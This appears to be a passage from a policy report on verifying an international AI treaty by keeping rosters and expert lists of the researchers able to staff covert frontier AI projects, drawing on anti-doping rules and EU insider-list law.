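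Sports bodies can easily check compliance with the notice rule because an athlete who breaks it competes in public. Work on a covert AI project isn't publicly visible, so a similar rule would affect only people who return to declared work.

Emil would be one of them. If he had to give six months' notice before joining the declared run in January 2029, he would be covered again from 1 July 2028, the day after his 12-month tail ended, so the two rules together would leave no gap. But Emil may not know in July where he wants to work in January, and six months is a long time for an employer to wait.

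Inspectors could instead let him start immediately and interview him about what he has done since leaving his last project. They would have to rely more on his honesty than a drug tester does, though they could compare his answers with those of his former colleagues.

### Getting off a person-based list

The simplest way to remove people from a person-based list is to have each listing expire automatically a fixed number of years after the person's last relevant work. Inspectors who wanted to keep someone on the list longer would have to give a reason. Without automatic expiry, each person would have to prove that they no longer belonged on the list.

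Retirement needs a clear procedure too. In New Zealand, an athlete who retires stays in the testing pool until she notifies the Sport Integrity Commission in writing, and the commission must confirm her removal in writing, according to its *Article 5*. A similar confirmation would let a retired engineer prove that she no longer had to file reports. Since an engineer can retire at 40 and still advise a project from home, it should also say that her duties will resume if she returns to the field.

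A change of field is harder to assess. An engineer who now runs a restaurant has clearly left the field, but one who trains models to read medical scans still uses many of the same skills. A practical test is whether the engineer's current work keeps her knowledge of frontier methods up to date. Under this test, the restaurant owner could come off the list early, while the medical researcher would stay on it until her entry expired.

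Appeals should cover mistaken identity and disputes about what someone's work involved. Under the anti-doping code, if the authority takes unreasonably long to decide on a request from an athlete who needs a banned medicine, the athlete can treat the delay as a refusal and appeal. The same rule would prevent a government from keeping a researcher on the list by never answering her.

A dishonest state could also misuse these exits. If it alone approved removals, it could certify that 20 engineers had retired and then hire them for a covert project. Inspectors should therefore hear about each removal in advance and have a limited time, perhaps 60 days, to interview the person and object. This would keep people who really were retiring on the list for two more months.

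After someone leaves the list, the verifying body has to decide which of their records to keep. The anti-doping code requires authorities to destroy information about an athlete's whereabouts once it is no longer relevant. But old records can be valuable. UNMOVIC used them to challenge Iraq's list of chemical weapons staff. The verifying body could delete addresses and interview notes and keep only names and dates of work in a sealed file. Inspectors could open the file if they had evidence of a violation.

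### Does lifelong coverage punish people for lawful work?

Under a past-work criterion with no expiry, a researcher who lawfully trained language models in 2024 might have to report her jobs for the rest of her life. She would have reason to see this as a punishment, especially if she could go to prison for missing a report.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were lawful when they committed them. A treaty could comply because it would penalise a failure to report after the rules took effect, not the work done in 2024. Governments could also argue that the duty was meant to prevent a future danger, but neither argument would reduce the burden on the person who has to report.

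The American intelligence rule is an imperfect precedent for such a duty because most AI researchers chose their work without the kind of warning that intelligence staff get. Agencies must require staff in covered jobs to sign a reporting agreement and must tell them how to opt out of those jobs. When Congress introduced the permanent ban, it applied the ban only to people who held a covered job after the new regulations came out.

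However, an AI treaty would lose much of its value if it exempted everyone who had qualified before it took effect, because the people who already know how to train frontier models are the ones a covert project would want. If the treaty also halted frontier research, few people would gain the relevant expertise afterwards, and the list of covered people would be nearly empty.

The treaty could instead limit what it asks of existing researchers and pay them for it. Paying each of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data $5,000 a year, the cost of being listed in the earlier example, would take about $105 million annually. That is less than the cost of training one of the largest models of 2025. Money would not protect a researcher whose government used the list against her, so she would still need the right to appeal and a definite end date for her listing.

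While research continues, covering people for a few years after they leave a project would span the period of greatest risk, so lifelong coverage is hard to justify. Under a halt, the case for longer coverage is stronger, but coverage still need not be lifelong. The treaty could list people for three years at a time and require inspectors to show, before each renewal, that the person's knowledge would still help a covert project.

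## Can the two models be combined?

A treaty could combine the models in at least three ways. It could keep people on project rosters for a fixed time after they leave. It could keep a short standing list of the most critical experts alongside the rosters. Or it could build a standing list entirely from past rosters, so that declared work is the evidence of expertise. EU securities law already uses a mixed system, in which companies keep a separate list for each confidential deal and may keep another for people who always have access to everything.

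### How each combination would run

A project roster with a tail period, which keeps people covered for a set time after they leave, requires the fewest new procedures. If Ana is on the roster for a declared training run and leaves to teach, the developer's last entry for her records her new employer, and she keeps confirming where she works until the tail ends. Nobody has to judge her expertise, but a technician who replaced failed chips gets the same tail as the lead researcher.

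A treaty could combine the two models by keeping developers' rosters and adding a short list of experts. Each state would enrol its most critical experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, who would report job changes wherever they work. A state might leave out its best people, so other states should be able to nominate them, though each nomination could reveal what the nominating state's intelligence service knows. Because the list is short, disputes over who counts as an expert would affect hundreds of people rather than tens of thousands.

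To build a list from past rosters, the verifying body would select people who had held certain roles on a declared project, such as designing the training method, and keep them on the list for several years. The researcher would stay on the list after leaving, but the technician would not. Developers would have a reason to give people humbler job titles, and they already differ widely in whom they call a "core" contributor. The list would also be empty on the treaty's first day unless states had to file rosters for projects that had already ended.

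| Person in October 2027 | Rosters with a 12-month tail | Rosters plus a short expert list | Rosters plus a list built from past rosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who left a declared run in the summer | Yes | Only if she is among the critical few | Yes, if her role qualified |
| A technician who left the same run | Yes | No | No |
| Ben, who has never joined a declared run | No | Only if a state names him | No |

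### What a second list adds

Rosters help inspectors check declared projects, while a standing list can point towards undeclared ones. Comparing the lists could help with both.

Suppose that 240 of the 300 people on an expert list work on declared projects. If, as in the earlier estimate, 12% leave their employers each year and 40% of those go somewhere with no declared project, about three should drop off the rosters each quarter. In one quarter 14 do, and nine of them report no new job. A covert project may have hired them, but they may instead be founding a company together, or a former employer may be paying them not to join rivals. Inspectors could interview the nine separately, and ask for salary records or talk to any investors.

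The comparison can also expose an incomplete roster. Suppose five declared projects each plan to use 10^25 FLOP and list between 20 and 45 experts, while a sixth project of the same size lists three. The sixth developer may have left people off the roster because they also work on something it has not declared. Or it may be repeating a published method and using AI agents for most of the work, which takes few experts. The training code would help to distinguish the two, since a new method would have needed people to develop it.

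Only a large gap would justify such questions, because honest projects can vary widely in size. The check will also weaken as AI agents take over more of the research.

A short expert list is the best of the three for these comparisons because it does not depend on developers' filings. A tail or a list built from past rosters can show that a known person has disappeared, but anyone developers have always omitted will be missing from both lists.

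### Insider lists in the EU

Article 18 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires companies that issue shares or bonds to list everyone working for them, including outside advisers and accountants, who has access to confidential information that could move a price. The lists help regulators investigate insider dealing, which is trading on such information.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1291* (2026), which took effect on 5 July, contains the current templates. Each piece of inside information, such as a planned merger, has its own section. For each person, the company enters a name, a work telephone number, a national identification number or date of birth, and the reason she is an insider. It also enters the date and time she gained access and the date and time she lost it. An optional section covers permanent insiders, who have access to all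 inside information at all times. The company does not repeat their names in the other sections. For an outside firm, it names only one contact person, and the firm keeps its own list.

The deal section of an insider list closely resembles a project roster. The permanent section resembles person-based coverage less closely, because it depends on a person's position rather than her knowledge. A finance director who resigns stops being a permanent insider, however much she remembers, and the template has no field for her next employer. The old template recorded only when someone joined the permanent section. The new one also records when access ended, so former insiders should apparently stay on the list with an end date, according to *New ITS on Insider Lists*, a guide to the changes by the law firm Ganado.

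The first proposal for the EU's Listing Act of 2024, which aimed to make it easier for companies to raise money on public markets, would broadly have replaced deal-specific lists with lists of permanent insiders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) raised "substantial concerns", according to Walkers' *Listing Act Part 2 Market Abuse Changes* (2024). The final law kept both kinds of list and told the Commission to extend to everyone a shorter format previously reserved for certain smaller companies. Companies on special markets for small firms may still list only people with regular access to inside information, unless their government requires more.

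National regulators requested insider lists at least 1,388 times between July 2016 and June 2019, according to ESMA's *MAR Review report* (2020), and they called the lists critical to completing their investigations. Twelve regulators usually asked for both the deal-specific lists and the permanent section, about ten asked mostly or only for deal-specific lists, and two asked mostly for the permanent section. ESMA did not count how many cases the lists helped to solve.

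Companies complained that the old format required too much personal data. They unanimously rejected tracking exactly who had read a document, saying it would be too expensive or even impossible. ESMA settled for a list of the people who, to the company's best knowledge, had seen the information, and allowed companies to include doubtful cases. An AI roster based on who can alter a project's code or machines would avoid some of this difficulty, because access permissions are easier to check than what someone has read.

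ESMA found companies using the permanent section instead of deal-specific lists and filling it with people who did not belong there. It insisted that the section cover a limited group and never replace the other lists. But the definition is so narrow when read strictly that Heuking (2025), a German law firm, expected few people to qualify, if any. A short list of critical AI experts could likewise end up including too many people or almost none.

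The EU's 2026 insider list templates dropped home addresses, personal telephone numbers and birth surnames. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) welcomed the cut in the draft rules and recommended limiting how long companies keep the data. The final version sets a limit of five years after a person leaves the list. BETTER FINANCE, an investor group, had objected in its *ESMA Consultation Answer* that fewer details would make insiders harder to trace. ESMA did not analyse the costs and benefits of the change, so it is unclear how much work the new format saves. Britain has not adopted it, so companies listed in both Britain and the EU now face two sets of requirements (Arthur Cox, *EU MAR reforms new insider list format applies from 5 July 2026*, 2026). Treaty parties would need to agree on a single template, or inspectors would struggle to match the parties' lists.

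The parallel with a treaty has limits. A financial regulator can tell from a suspicious trade which list to ask for, but a covert AI project may produce no visible event. The regulator can also compel a company to hand over its list, whereas a treaty body must deal with a state, which may itself be the violator. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and respond within five days. But a challenge inspection of a suspected site needs consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If American experts went missing from both lists, the United States could block the inspection.

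### Which agreement needs which list?

The right list depends on what the agreement restricts.

| Agreement | People inspectors most need to know about | Suitable list |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Staff of those runs | Project rosters |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Its developers and testers | Project rosters that include testers |
| Limit on the size of training runs | Staff of permitted runs and people who recently left them | Rosters with a tail |
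| Ban on some kinds of research | Anyone able to do it, on a project or not | Standing expert list |

If an agreement limits training runs, people working on the largest permitted runs can tell inspectors whether a developer has understated how much computing power it used. A research ban also concerns people outside any declared project, so Scher and colleagues' draft covers those who have "previously worked" on restricted topics.

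This match works less well for an agreement that tightens in stages. Scher and colleagues sketch one such path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China start by issuing a joint declaration and sharing limited information. Next, they notify each other of major training runs and exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems. They then negotiate limits on training and research, which take effect in a later stage. The early reports would describe each system's purpose, hardware and data centres, but the sketch does not mention staff.

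Suppose notification begins in 2028 and the research ban in 2031. If the parties chose the best list for each stage only when that stage began, they would keep rosters from 2028 and start an expert list in 2031. With a 12-month tail, inspectors would by then have stopped tracking everyone who left declared work before 2030, including people who knew the newly banned methods. These people's governments would have to find them again, and a government planning to cheat would make little effort to do so. An agreement that is likely to tighten therefore needs to preserve its early rosters, even if nobody uses them at first.

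One way to do this is delayed disclosure, in which a state seals a list now and reveals it later. Harack and colleagues suggest that the delay could be long at first and shrink gradually. The sealed information could be false without anyone finding out for years, so inspectors should be able to open some of it at random. In the example, they might open one roster in 20 each year and the rest when the research ban began.

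If the rosters were kept, an engineer who joined a declared run in 2028 expecting a few interviews could find in 2031 that her name had gone onto a long-term list. Her government should warn her of this from the start, but the warning might put some researchers off declared projects, which would make the early stage less effective.

### The case against combining

A second list brings more disputes. If each list has errors in 2% of its entries, and the errors are unrelated, about 4% of the people on both will have entries that do not match. For 5,000 people, that is about 200 discrepancies, compared with 100 errors on either list alone. Most would come from late reports or misspelled names. The EU avoids many such discrepancies by not entering permanent insiders twice, but under a treaty with the same rule, there would no longer be two records of the same person to compare.

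A combined system would also have more data to protect. Someone who stole both an expert list and the rosters could see which project each of a country's most important researchers was working on, which neither would reveal alone. Harack and colleagues warn that combining verification methods may threaten a state's security more than any single method would. Separate organisations could store the lists and compare them only on a secure computer, though this would add to the cost.

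The most serious objection is that both lists may miss the same people. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a violator has a 20% chance of defeating one verification method and a 5% chance of defeating another. If the methods are independent, the chance of defeating both is 20% × 5% = 1%. But if one ministry compiles both lists, it can leave Ben off both with a single decision. In the worst case, the chance of defeating both stays at 5%, the same as with the stronger method alone.

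The lists would be more independent if developers filed the rosters and other states helped to choose the experts. Even so, Ben will not appear on either list if he has published nothing and only his own government knows what he can do.
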